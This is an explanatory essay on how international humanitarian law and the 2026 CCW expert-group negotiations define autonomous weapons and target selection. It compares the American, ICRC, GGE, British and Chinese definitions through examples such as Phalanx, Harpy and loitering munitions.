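# Meaningful human control in weapons law and what it says about machine agency

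## Weapons law and the question of what a machine does by itself

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, though definitions differ in detail. States have argued about these weapons for more than a decade, mainly at the United Nations in Geneva, where they are called lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The debate falls under international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict and which many soldiers call the law of war. Campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", by which they mean real rather than nominal control by people over each use of force. Several military powers prefer looser wording or no new rule.

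To write any rule on the subject, diplomats had to say when a weapon does something by itself and when it only carries out a person's decision. They came to this question through much older rules about how people may attack each other.

### Three rules for an attacker

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. A soldier firing from a trench is a lawful target, but not once wounded and out of the fight. Swissinfo reports the fear that an autonomous weapon could not tell the difference in real time.

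Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose a sniper fires from the roof of an apartment block where sixty people live. He is a lawful target, but a bomb that kills him and brings down the building is still unlawful, because stopping one sniper does not justify that many deaths. The law gives no formula for comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which are different kinds of things, and a commander has to forecast both.

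The third rule, precautions in attack, requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians. They must check the target, choose the means and time of attack that do least harm, and call off the attack if the facts change. An air force that can destroy a munitions factory as well by night as by day should attack at night, when the workers are at home. If the pilot sees on the approach that a night shift is working, the pilot must reassess the attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains the fullest written version of these rules. The United States and Turkey, among others, have not joined it, though customary law binds them to the core of the rules.

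The rules bind the commanders who plan attacks, the soldiers who carry them out, and the states and armed groups they fight for, but not machines, so a missile cannot break the law. When one hits a hospital, investigators ask what the people who launched it knew, what they expected and what they could have checked. This works well enough for a rifle, because the soldier judges the target and fires at it within a few seconds. With an autonomous weapon, hours can pass between the judgment and the strike. An officer may launch it at noon with a description of what to hit, and at two o'clock it strikes something the officer has never seen. The officer must still judge distinction, proportionality and precautions, but has to do so in advance and in general terms. Lawyers therefore care a great deal about how much the weapon settles in those two hours.

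### A treaty that runs on consensus

States took the problem to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with separate protocols that restrict particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has five protocols so far, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons would like a sixth. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. For that reason, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), any deal was likely to be limited to modest terms that every party could accept.

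A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all the parties, does the detailed work. It drafts texts and submits them to the parties' conferences, but it cannot bind anyone.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial automatic transcript of the group's session of 3 September 2026, records an example of consensus decision-making. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had used the word "shall" in a paragraph of his draft. Some delegations would not accept it because "shall" is treaty language. Changing it to "should" risked weakening duties that states already have, so he removed the whole paragraph. Austria's delegate regretted losing the paragraph, which had covered manufacturing among other things, but continued with the remaining text.

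States can also agree on a text without agreeing on what it means. In the United Nations transcript of the group's last day, Turkey offers to join the consensus on the understanding that each "must" in the report only restates a given state's existing obligations, and that the passages on control and human judgment set no new legal standard. The wording of one of these texts does not by itself show that 128 governments rejected an idea that is missing or agreed on the meaning of one that stayed in.

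### From the 2012 directive to the 2026 mandate

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first national policy on autonomous weapons. It called for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons, proposed meaningful human control as the standard, and a coalition now called Stop Killer Robots began to press for a ban.

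Talks in Geneva have run since 2014 (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*). The parties set up the GGE at their Fifth Review Conference in 2016, and the United Nations' *Final report* (2025) cites that decision as the source of the group's authority. The group first met in 2017, and in 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, which it annexed to its report. The principles state, among other things, that IHL applies in full to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, since nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

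The group's 2023 report went a little further. According to the summary in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of an operation, and must not deploy a weapon that cannot comply with the law. In November of that year the parties gave the group the larger task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty.

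That took three years and thirty days of formal meetings. In den Bosch repeatedly revised a draft, the "rolling text", and the group adopted the result by consensus on 4 September 2026. The adoption actually came later, because he had stopped the clock, a diplomatic fiction that lets a session continue past its deadline. Human Rights Watch says the session ended in the early hours of 5 September.

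He described the report's contents the following week, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report characterises the weapons, affirms that IHL applies, requires control and human judgment, and sets out measures on responsibility and on reducing risk at various stages of a weapon's life. According to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, the final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of the systems, and it now covers only IHL instead of international law as a whole. The organisation blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Austria's delegate gave a similar account without naming anyone, saying that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes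 at the last minute.

The Seventh Review Conference, which ran from 16 November to early on Saturday 21 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the result. Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, recorded how the wording weakened. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" was in brackets as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft referred first to a "framework protocol", then to a plain protocol, then to an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then to one with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions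 and restrictions had been removed.

The GGE has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is over, according to Jurist. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the outcome "a significant step forward" alongside a news report that calls it a minimal consensus. Both descriptions are fair, because the group has a mandate to produce an instrument for the first time, rather than only list elements of one, but any single party can still stop that instrument from becoming law.

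### Who wants what

The states that seek a treaty say that time is short and that countries will increasingly interpret the law differently. Austria told the September meeting that humans must always remain in control, and that a protocol should "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Many of these states favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some systems and regulate the rest. France interprets the September report as already confirming that structure. It would accept a negotiating mandate but did not insist on one.

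Their numbers grew quickly in 2026. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. By the end of the September session the figures were 76 and 70, the latter a majority of the CCW's 128 parties. The latest count is in the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the Review Conference. The jump to 98 calls for some caution because Jurist describes these states as "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which includes more than firm supporters, and because the coalition also lobbies on the issue.

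The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, takes the same position for a different reason. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) argues that the users of such a weapon likely will not know who or what it will strike, or when and where. If that is right, the problem is fundamental, because each of the three rules assumes that an attacker can foresee roughly what will happen. The ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General had jointly called for a binding instrument by the end of 2026, a deadline that has now nearly passed.

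Russia's delegate told the September meeting that IHL already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that he saw no convincing argument for adding restrictions or prohibitions in advance. He said that autonomous weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm of war. He also called human control an important element of compliance, but said each state should choose its forms and methods.

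The United States took a warmer tone in September. Its delegate praised the new characterisation and the paragraphs on control and human judgment, and asked for a multi-year mandate, with more sessions and specialist subgroups, to work out how existing IHL rules apply. The delegate also proposed that states voluntarily share information about their practice. Jurist reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions at the Review Conference. Løvold blames both powers for the outcome in his headline, but in his account of the last night, Russia is the one that holds out.

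China said very little. It supports developing rules further within the CCW and wanted the next mandate to be acceptable to all, which commits it to neither side. India asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Turkey opposes treating the group's work as a step towards binding law.

Nearly everyone in these debates, including Russia, says that humans should keep control and that existing law applies. They disagree about whether that law is enough. Supporters of a new treaty think that states wrote the laws of war without automated targeting in mind, so a government can claim to comply even when its officers know almost nothing about what their weapons will hit. Opponents answer that existing duties already cover such an officer, and that a new prohibition might rule out weapons that spare civilians. Both arguments depend on some account of what the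 weapon decides and what the officer does.

### Acting by itself, without intentions

This difficulty affects even the question of whether these weapons exist. The ICRC wrote in August 2026 that they are already a reality. Yet Swissinfo reports that at a press conference before the Review Conference, the UN and the ICRC could not confirm that anyone had ever used one. Activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few conflict zones but had not been widely deployed. Secrecy explains part of the disagreement, and another part is probably that people have different machines in mind.

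The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) describes systems by function, covering those that can "identify, select, and engage a target" when no human operator intervenes. In den Bosch stated for the record on the last day of the September session that, in the final version, the words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, and that a system's intended purpose and primary function don't matter. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria but did not adopt them.

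He was ruling out designers' purposes, but the test also ignores any purpose the machine itself might have. This is attractive because engineers can test what a drone is able to do on a range, whereas a manufacturer can market the same drone as a scout or as a hunter. Delegations that could barely agree on the word "should" were also not going to agree on whether software has purposes of its own.

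Philosophers often explain action through intention, saying that an agent acts when it does something for a reason of its own. The Geneva drafters asked which decisions people had stopped making, without first settling whether a machine can have reasons. In that sense, weapons law contains a practical theory of machine agency. Anyone who has to define goal-directed AI in a rule faces a version of the same problem, which is how far a definition can get by referring to capabilities and the decisions people no longer make, without referring to intentions.

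Even in a simple case, it can be hard to say who or what chose the target. An officer sends a drone to patrol a valley for two hours and strike tanks. It passes over two tanks and hits the third. The officer chose the valley, the hours and the kind of target, but no person chose the third tank, which leaves open whether the drone did.

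## When a weapon counts as autonomous

Most lawyers would call the drone over the valley an autonomous weapon, because nobody had picked out the third tank before the drone struck it. But Britain and China have both used official definitions that would exclude it. The drone does not understand its orders well enough to meet Britain's definition, and it falls outside China's partly because somebody could call it back.

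### The American definitions

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This is the latest published version, which the White House ordered the department to update in 2026. The 2012 version had "human operator". Dropping "human" changed little because, as the international lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the glossary defines an operator as a person.

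An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is a type of autonomous weapon designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. Under US policy, a weapon with a stop button is still autonomous if it will fire unless someone stops it.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Only the choice of target must stay with a person. The machine can find, track and identify possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot and steer the missile over the last stretch. The category also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target after launch, provided the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in the seeker's view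 when it switches on.

None of these definitions is limited to lethal weapons. The directive also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force, so a device that selects and jams hostile drones on its own can be an autonomous weapon.

### From the Red Cross to paragraph 25

The ICRC brought the idea of "critical functions" into the Geneva talks in 2014. Modern weapons automate many functions that cause no concern, such as navigation, flight control and self-diagnosis, and the ICRC wanted to isolate the ones that do, which are selecting and attacking targets. Its 2026 wording, as Sari quotes it, covers "weapons systems that select and engage" one or more targets without human intervention. This leaves out the word "can" from the American definition, though the ICRC may not have meant anything by that. In 2015 the ICRC explained that attacking a target could mean intercepting, neutralising, damaging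 or destroying it, so missiles and trucks count as targets as well as people.

The CCW Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took much longer. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still listed what counts as such a system among the main disagreements, and thought the group might well fail to reach consensus. A draft of November 2024 covered systems that could "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. By December 2025 the "and/or" had been removed, so a system had to identify, select and engage a target to qualify. The group attached three riders to that draft. A system still qualifies if a person sets the parameters of its targets. It also qualifies even if people can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment. Finally, the group can revise the wording later and perhaps exclude certain types of system.

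The final definition, in paragraph 25 of the September 2026 report, covers any weapon, or set of weapons, combined with technological components "operating together". The combination counts if it is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of causing "loss of life" by doing so, while nobody operating it intervenes. A further sentence excludes a system when the people behind the attack have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets.

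The words about loss of life were added very late. At the United Nations meeting of 31 August, South Korea asked for "with lethal force" in the opening sentence because the group's mandate concerns lethal weapons in the plain sense. Panama objected that lethality has no basis in IHL, which protects people from injury as well as death, and property from destruction. New Zealand warned that any such addition would need to state that "lethal" refers to what the weapon is capable of, since on a given day it might only injure someone or wreck a vehicle. The outcome was roughly what New Zealand had advised. Loss of life went into the text, but the ruling by in den Bosch on the words "is capable of" expressly covered "the manner of engagement", according to the United Nations transcript. A system that has only destroyed empty radar vans therefore falls under paragraph 25 if it could kill the crew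 of an occupied one.

### Two definitions with a higher bar

In 2011 the UK Ministry of Defence described autonomous systems as able to understand "higher level intent and direction", and accepted that people might not be able to predict their individual actions. By that standard, the drone over the valley would count as autonomous only if it could understand why the commander wanted tanks destroyed and decide for itself what to do about them. Wyatt, in *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?*, agrees with critics who call this definition a distraction, because it takes no account of the weapons that states are actually developing.

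The British idea now looks less fanciful. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the company Scale AI describes a form of "agentic warfare" in which AI systems plan and carry out actions in several steps. But the software that interprets the commander's orders may run at headquarters while a much simpler weapon fires. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, judged that the GGE's draft would not cover software that only informs targeting decisions.

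China's definition dates from April 2018, when it became the first permanent member of the Security Council to endorse a ban on using these weapons. It listed five features:

- a sufficient payload, with lethal intent
- no human intervention or control during the entire process of executing a task
- no means of stopping the device once it is active
- an indiscriminate effect, so that it kills and maims whatever the conditions or targets
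- an ability to learn from its surroundings and expand its functions beyond what people expect

If a weapon must meet all five criteria, the definition covers almost nothing. Wyatt notes that the third criterion excludes any weapon a supervisor can override, and that states are very unlikely to deploy one they cannot deactivate. IHL already forbids weapons that nobody can aim at a lawful target, so the fourth criterion limits the ban to weapons that are already illegal. Campaigners welcomed China's announcement at first, but under this definition a government can support a ban without giving up any weapon it would want to build.

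### Capability, purpose and use

Suppose an army buys a small armed drone whose software can recognise vehicles and dive on them. The manufacturer sold it for reconnaissance under a pilot's control, and so far pilots have flown every mission. Whether the drone is autonomous depends on the definition. Under a definition based on capability, it is, because the software can attack without a pilot. Under one based on purpose, it probably isn't, because neither the manufacturer nor the army intended to use that function. Under one based on use, the answer can change from one flight to the next, depending on whether a pilot or the software is in control.

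Each basis has a drawback. A capability test counts functions that nobody switches on, and a software update can change the classification of a whole fleet at once. Purpose is easy to misstate, because the government that wants the weapon also writes the documents that describe what it is for. A test based on use fits the law of attack well, and Wyatt cites the legal scholar Heather Harrison Dinniss, who argued that the purpose of a deployment and the user's intention matter more than the weapon's inherent nature. But such a test gives little help to an official deciding whether to license an export before anyone has used the weapon.

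A statement by in den Bosch on 4 September 2026 confirmed that the GGE had chosen capability over purpose and primary function as the test. Earlier that week, Ireland had opposed inserting "designed to" because it would open a loophole. Under a text based on primary function, the owners of a naval defence gun could have argued that it was not covered, because its primary function is to shoot down missiles.

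Paragraph 25 starts from a weapon's capability, but how the weapon is used also affects whether it counts as autonomous. The June 2026 draft excluded a system from the characterisation "when" the attackers determine the specific target, and the same weapon may meet that condition on one mission and fail it on the next.

The American directive mixes its tests differently. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select targets, while a semi-autonomous one "is intended to" engage only targets that an operator has selected. Read literally, the two categories overlap, because a weapon may be able to select targets even if the department intends that it never do so. The approval rules reduce the overlap by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the extra senior review only if the department does not intend it to act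 autonomously in any mode. Officials must document any finding that a weapon's intended use exempts it, and commanders need approval to use or modify it beyond that intended use.

Intention can work as a test within an organisation that keeps records and can discipline its officers. It is a much weaker test between rival states because they cannot check each other's intentions.

### Four weapons

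The table applies the five definitions to a landmine, a ship's close-in gun, a homing missile and a remotely piloted drone. Several of the answers depend on interpretation.

| Definition | Landmine | Ship's defence gun in automatic mode | Missile homing on a chosen target | Piloted drone with an unused autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Excluded by name | Yes, operator-supervised | No, semi-autonomous | Yes, if the department intends the mode to work that way |
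| ICRC, 2026 | Arguable | Yes | No | Probably not while a pilot picks the targets |
| GGE paragraph 25, 2026 | Probably not | Yes | No | Yes, except when people determine the specific target |
| United Kingdom, 2011 | No | No | No | No |
| China, 2018 | No | No | No | No |

A landmine fits the phrase "without further human intervention" because it can detonate years after a soldier buried it. TRENDS Research's *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (2025) counts anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines among existing autonomous weapons for that reason. Sari disagrees, because a typical mine has no criteria for choosing between targets and reacts to whatever steps on it. He is right about the simplest mines, but a fuse that fires under the weight of a truck and not of a person does sort targets crudely. The question has mattered less than it might in Geneva because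 the CCW's Amended Protocol II deals with mines separately.

An old mine that nobody can switch off also meets every part of China's definition except the ability to learn. It is lethal, works without people and kills indiscriminately.

The best-known close-in gun is the American Phalanx, which entered service in 1980 and which more than twenty other states have since adopted. According to Sari, it searches for incoming threats, evaluates and tracks them, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed them, all without input from the operator during the engagement. That makes it autonomous under the directive, even when a sailor is watching and can override it. It also falls within paragraph 25, because it can engage aircraft as well as missiles, and aircraft may have crews. China's definition excludes it because the sailor can override it.

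Homing missiles are harder to classify because the same hardware can count as autonomous or not, depending on how the crew uses it. An anti-radiation missile follows a radar's emissions. If the crew fires it at a particular radar they have already identified, the seeker only improves the missile's aim. The Israeli Harpy also follows radar emissions, but its operators launch it into an area where it searches for any radar whose signal matches its library and attacks without further confirmation. Sari treats the Harpy as genuinely selecting targets and the missile as not doing so. He adds that a homing missile moves towards the Harpy's category, without any internal change, if the crew widens the release settings so that the seeker may attack any target of a given class within a search area.

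The Altius 600 and 700, made by the American company Anduril, may be real examples of the drone with an unused mode, since they can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril has marketed them with an operator who supervises and can step in, yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that a weapon's autonomy depends on "the choice to let it do so" as well as on its technical capacity. In den Bosch's statement gives that choice much less weight. On his account, the drone has the relevant capability whatever the manual allows, and it stops counting as autonomous only when a person selects the specific target.

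The same difference affects a long-running argument about what Turkish Kargu-2 drones did in Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces there had used the drone against retreating fighters, and described a capability to "fire, forget and find". The manufacturer, STM, says a human operator carries out the drone's strikes and disputes that it was fully autonomous. If capability alone decides whether a weapon is autonomous, that argument matters less than an engineer's assessment of what the drone could have done.

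### What the directive leaves out

The U.S. Department of Defense directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapon systems.

Most of these exclusions follow from the definition. An unguided shell cannot select a target. An operator steers a wire-guided missile all the way to its target. An unarmed scout drone may find a target but cannot engage it, and a system that is not a weapon is excluded because the definition covers only weapons. Unexploded ordnance probably belongs here too, since a dud bomb that explodes under a plough has already failed at its task and does not select a new target.

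The directive also excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so its drafters accepted that such capabilities can be autonomous. Malicious software that spreads through a network and disables every machine matching a stored description behaves much like a Harpy. The directive covers non-kinetic force elsewhere, so the lack of an explosion cannot be the reason for the exclusion. The drafters seem to have decided to handle cyber operations under other rules.

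Mines are also excluded partly as a matter of policy. The exclusion covers every mine, even a sea mine triggered by the engine noise of a particular class of ship, which is selective by any ordinary standard. When the United States argued in Geneva for keeping mines out of the discussion, it pointed to Amended Protocol II as an existing legal framework. That is a good reason to avoid writing a second set of rules, but it does not show that mines never select targets. Anyone who copies the American definition without its list of exclusions will include some mines and a good deal of malware.

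### Does a functional test cover too much?

Critics of the American and ICRC definitions complain that they cover far more weapons than many people who cite them realise. The definitions don't require a weapon to be intelligent, to learn or to endanger civilians, so Phalanx, a ship's gun from 1980, qualifies alongside a drone that hunts people. Anyone who argues that autonomous weapons are wrong because a machine should never decide to kill a human being therefore also condemns Phalanx, which mostly shoots at missiles. Writers also misunderstand each other when one is thinking of Phalanx and another of a robot infantryman.

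Paragraph 25 may also be too broad in another way. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated". In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari explains that this excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The final text refers only to components "operating together". In den Bosch told delegates that the meaning was the same, but Sari doubts it. In a network, the sensor that finds a target, the computer that confirms it and the launcher that fires may all change with the circumstances, so it is not always possible to say beforehand which combination is the weapon. Since the test is capability, a sensor might count merely because it could contribute to an attack, and a state might then have to review it as part of a weapon. A Just Security article raises a similar concern about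 the directive, which attaches autonomy to individual weapon systems although it may increasingly belong to the network that connects them.

The usual answer to the complaint about old weapons is that a definition only decides what a rule is about, and the rule can then treat different weapons differently. American policy already works this way. Phalanx counts as autonomous, but the directive doesn't require the senior review for supervised systems that defend crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks. In Geneva, Germany preferred a characterisation that was too broad to one that was too narrow. Ireland told the United Nations meeting that searching for a watertight definition before negotiations was futile. The December 2025 draft expressly allowed for later exclusions, and the final report still leaves room for future understandings.

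This answer works less well for a ban than for a rule with graduated duties. If states prohibited everything in paragraph 25, naval defence guns would become illegal unless the parties agreed on an exception, which any one of them could block under the CCW's consensus rule. A list of exempt weapon types would also do little to address Sari's networks, whose membership changes during an operation. Even so, it is safer to define autonomous weapons too broadly than too narrowly. States can openly add exceptions to a broad definition, whereas a narrow one like China's excludes weapons before anyone has discussed them.

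### Why "fully autonomous" has no settled meaning

The directive's glossary doesn't define "fully autonomous", although people often use the phrase to describe what the directive covers. Wyatt uses it this way too, which would make Phalanx fully autonomous. But he also writes that no state has publicly acknowledged deploying a fully autonomous weapon, and he classes the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun that can operate without human supervision, as "highly automated".

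Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme in the campaign for a ban, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that operate without meaningful human control, so that the weapon can determine where, how and against whom force is used. Just Security reserves the term for weapons that are both able and authorised to select and engage targets alone, although the directive's definition does not mention authorisation. "Fully" could also mean that the machine handles the whole targeting process, from discovering possible targets to validating them. Sari considers that unrealistic in a deployed weapon for now, since even headquarters with far more computing power have automated only individual tasks.

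Wyatt treats autonomy as a spectrum that differs from function to function, with people always involved somewhere, if only in building the weapon or deciding to deploy it. A drone may navigate entirely by itself without selecting its target, while a ship's gun selects targets but relies on the ship to move. The confusion comes from assuming that autonomy is a single quantity that a machine can have in full.

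The phrase has already caused trouble outside diplomacy. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in a dispute that included the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If a contract barred such use without defining "fully autonomous", a broad reading could keep Claude out of a naval gun, while a narrow one would allow it in every weapon now in service.

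## What it means for a machine to select a target

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the verb "select" but don't explain it. The glossary of the U.S. Department of Defense directive, however, defines target selection as the "identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets" for engagement. This makes selection sound like a single act.

Armies start with many things they might attack and discard most of them in stages, with different people applying different criteria at each stage. Sari uses this to argue that target selection is a chain of steps, and that an autonomous weapon takes over only some of them, mostly near the end.

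### From permitted targets to positive identification

NATO's procedure is the joint targeting cycle. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political governing body, first decides which sets of targets NATO forces may consider. The commander then issues guidance, and staff draw up a list of places that nobody may strike.

Suppose analysts looking for targets find a fenced yard that may hold military fuel. They locate and describe it, work out what it does for the enemy, and add it to a list of candidates. Other staff check how accurate and recent the intelligence is. Reviewers then validate the target by checking whether the yard is a lawful military objective and whether the rules of engagement allow an attack. If it passes, it competes with other validated targets for the available aircraft and bombs. Planners estimate the harm to civilians, and the joint force commander approves a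 final ranked list. Even then, the crew sent to bomb the yard must obtain positive identification, which means establishing that the place in their sights is the one on the list.

When a rocket launcher drives out of a barn, there is no time for all this. For such cases NATO uses dynamic targeting, which has a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. People apply the same kinds of criteria more quickly and less formally, and a commander approves an attack on the newly detected launcher. In close combat, the person shooting may have to make the entire choice.

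The table shows how these steps are divided when an army sends a munition to search an area for one type of tank. The exact division varies between weapons.

| Step | What people do before activation | What the machine does after activation |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted target sets | Political leaders allow attacks on armoured vehicles | Nothing |
| Commander's guidance | Set the area and the places to avoid | Keeps within those limits |
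| Discovery | Judge that such tanks are probably in the area | Scans the area and detects objects |
| Development | Describe the type and build a target profile | Compares each object with the profile |
| Validation | Classify that type of tank as a military objective | Treats a match as sufficient |
| Prioritisation | Set an order of preference, if they want one | Ranks the matches if it finds several |
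| Approval | Authorise the mission | Treats a match as permission to attack |
| Positive identification | Decide how close a match must be | Applies that threshold to the object in view |

People have done a lot of the work here, and the machine mostly makes one comparison, whose result has to serve several purposes. But the people's work concerned a type of tank, and nobody has looked at the particular tank that the munition will hit. At the fuel yard, reviewers looked at intelligence about that particular yard before anyone attacked it.

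In the earlier example, the officer who sent a drone over the valley selected a type of target and a place to look, and the drone selected the third tank and hit it. Sari concludes that neither identification nor selection is fully automated even in a genuinely autonomous weapon. A rule therefore has to specify which part of the selection matters, and in both the American directive and the Geneva text, that part is the selection of the specific target.

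### This column, or any tank of this model

The directive's semi-autonomous category depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The glossary gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. It excludes general classes of targets and specific types of target, "such as a particular model of tank or aircraft".

The CCW expert group reached the same position only in its last week. One sentence in its draft included weapons for which people set only a range of potential targets, and another excluded weapons for which people determine the specific target or group of targets. At the United Nations meeting of 31 August 2026, the ICRC warned that "group of targets" could mean a whole class, "such as tanks in general". It wanted the text to read "group of specific targets".

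Pakistan's delegate said this mattered because soldiers in practice determine groups of targets by their characteristics. If a group defined that way counts as specific, the second sentence cancels the first and the characterisation covers very little. It would leave out a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time, which he called "the paradigm case". Switzerland had a similar worry about an order to attack all tanks in a populated area over an extended period.

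In den Bosch preferred "specific group of targets". He thought the ICRC's version would turn the members of the group back into individual targets and make the word "group" superfluous. Russia could accept his wording but not the ICRC's. Pakistan was willing to accept "specific" if the record showed that a group defined only by characteristics did not qualify.

On 4 September, according to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch recorded the understanding that a specific group is one the attackers have determined themselves, for example "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If they give the system only a class of objects and it works out which ones to attack, the weapon still falls within the characterisation. The only delegate to speak next, from Turkey, began by saying that she would not talk about paragraph 25.

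### One munition, two orders

Suppose an officer watches eight enemy tanks on a farm road through a scout drone's camera. She sends a munition that can recognise that model of tank to the road, where it strikes whichever of the eight its seeker finds first. Under the directive this is a semi-autonomous attack because she selected the formation, and paragraph 25 excludes it for the same reason. Neither text requires her to choose which tank in the formation is hit.

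An hour later she has lost sight of the column. She launches an identical munition, programmed to search a square 20 kilometres on each side and strike any tank of that model. She has not seen what is currently in those 400 square kilometres. This attack is autonomous under both texts.

The seeker, the software and the target profile are the same in both attacks. In the first, the officer saw the tanks, the road and its surroundings a few minutes before the strike. In the second, the munition might find one of the eight tanks she saw earlier, but it might also find a tank that her own side has captured and repaired, or one parked next to a clinic. She has specified what a target looks like, but which object the munition strikes depends on what happens to be in the box.

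Many cases fall between these two. If the column stops in a wood and she draws a box 500 metres wide around it, she is still attacking the tanks she saw, provided that no others have joined them. As she enlarges the box to allow for the time since she saw them, her target gradually changes from that column to any tank in the district. Neither the directive nor in den Bosch's statement limits the size of the box or the age of the sighting, so a commander who wants to avoid the label "autonomous" will be tempted to call every tank in a valley a formation.

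The best test is probably whether somebody found these particular tanks, by sight or through other intelligence, before launching the weapon. Pakistan was right that soldiers describe even a real formation by its characteristics. But a description of eight tanks that an officer has located is different from one that will apply to anything the weapon finds that fits it.

### Missiles that lock on after launch

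The directive counts missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures "maximize the probability" that only chosen targets are in the seeker's "acquisition basket". The basket is the area where the seeker can detect and lock onto something when it switches on, near where the crew expects the target to be.

A warship moving at 20 knots can travel about six kilometres in any direction during a missile's ten-minute flight. The crew firing the missile has to predict the ship's course, choose when the seeker should switch on and check that no other vessel is likely to be nearby. The missile will almost certainly find the intended ship on an empty sea, but in a busy strait it may find a ferry first.

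The classification therefore depends on what the crew knew and how carefully it fired. This makes sense if the question is whether a person chose the target, because in the first case someone did and the missile only had to reach it. But it makes a missile in storage hard to classify. The clause also sets no minimum probability, so a crew in the strait could follow the best available procedure, maximise its chances and still have three ships in the seeker's basket.

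Diplomats in Geneva disagreed about how far this tolerance should extend. China wanted to delete the sentence about sets of potential targets because it might bring ordinary missiles into the characterisation. Brazil had the opposite concern. Its delegate said that today's fire-and-forget weapons search only briefly, so their operators have a fair idea of the circumstances in which the weapons will strike. A loitering munition, which circles over an area before attacking, might search for a specific target for hours or even days, and the target could move into a town in that time.

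Brazil proposed that attackers should also have to determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement", and Switzerland supported the idea. In den Bosch's statement on the last day dealt only with who had determined the group of targets. On that reading, a munition that searches for one known vehicle for two days has not selected its target, however much has changed around the vehicle since launch. Brazil had identified a real gap, because people who choose a target can usually foresee the circumstances of the attack, but they cannot if the weapon searches for long enough.

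### Two verbs or three

While the group was working out who selects a target, it was also arguing about whether to add another verb to "select". In 2014 the ICRC had listed four functions: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking. The following year it reduced them to two and defined selecting broadly enough to include searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. In 2019 the expert group named three, referring to autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target".

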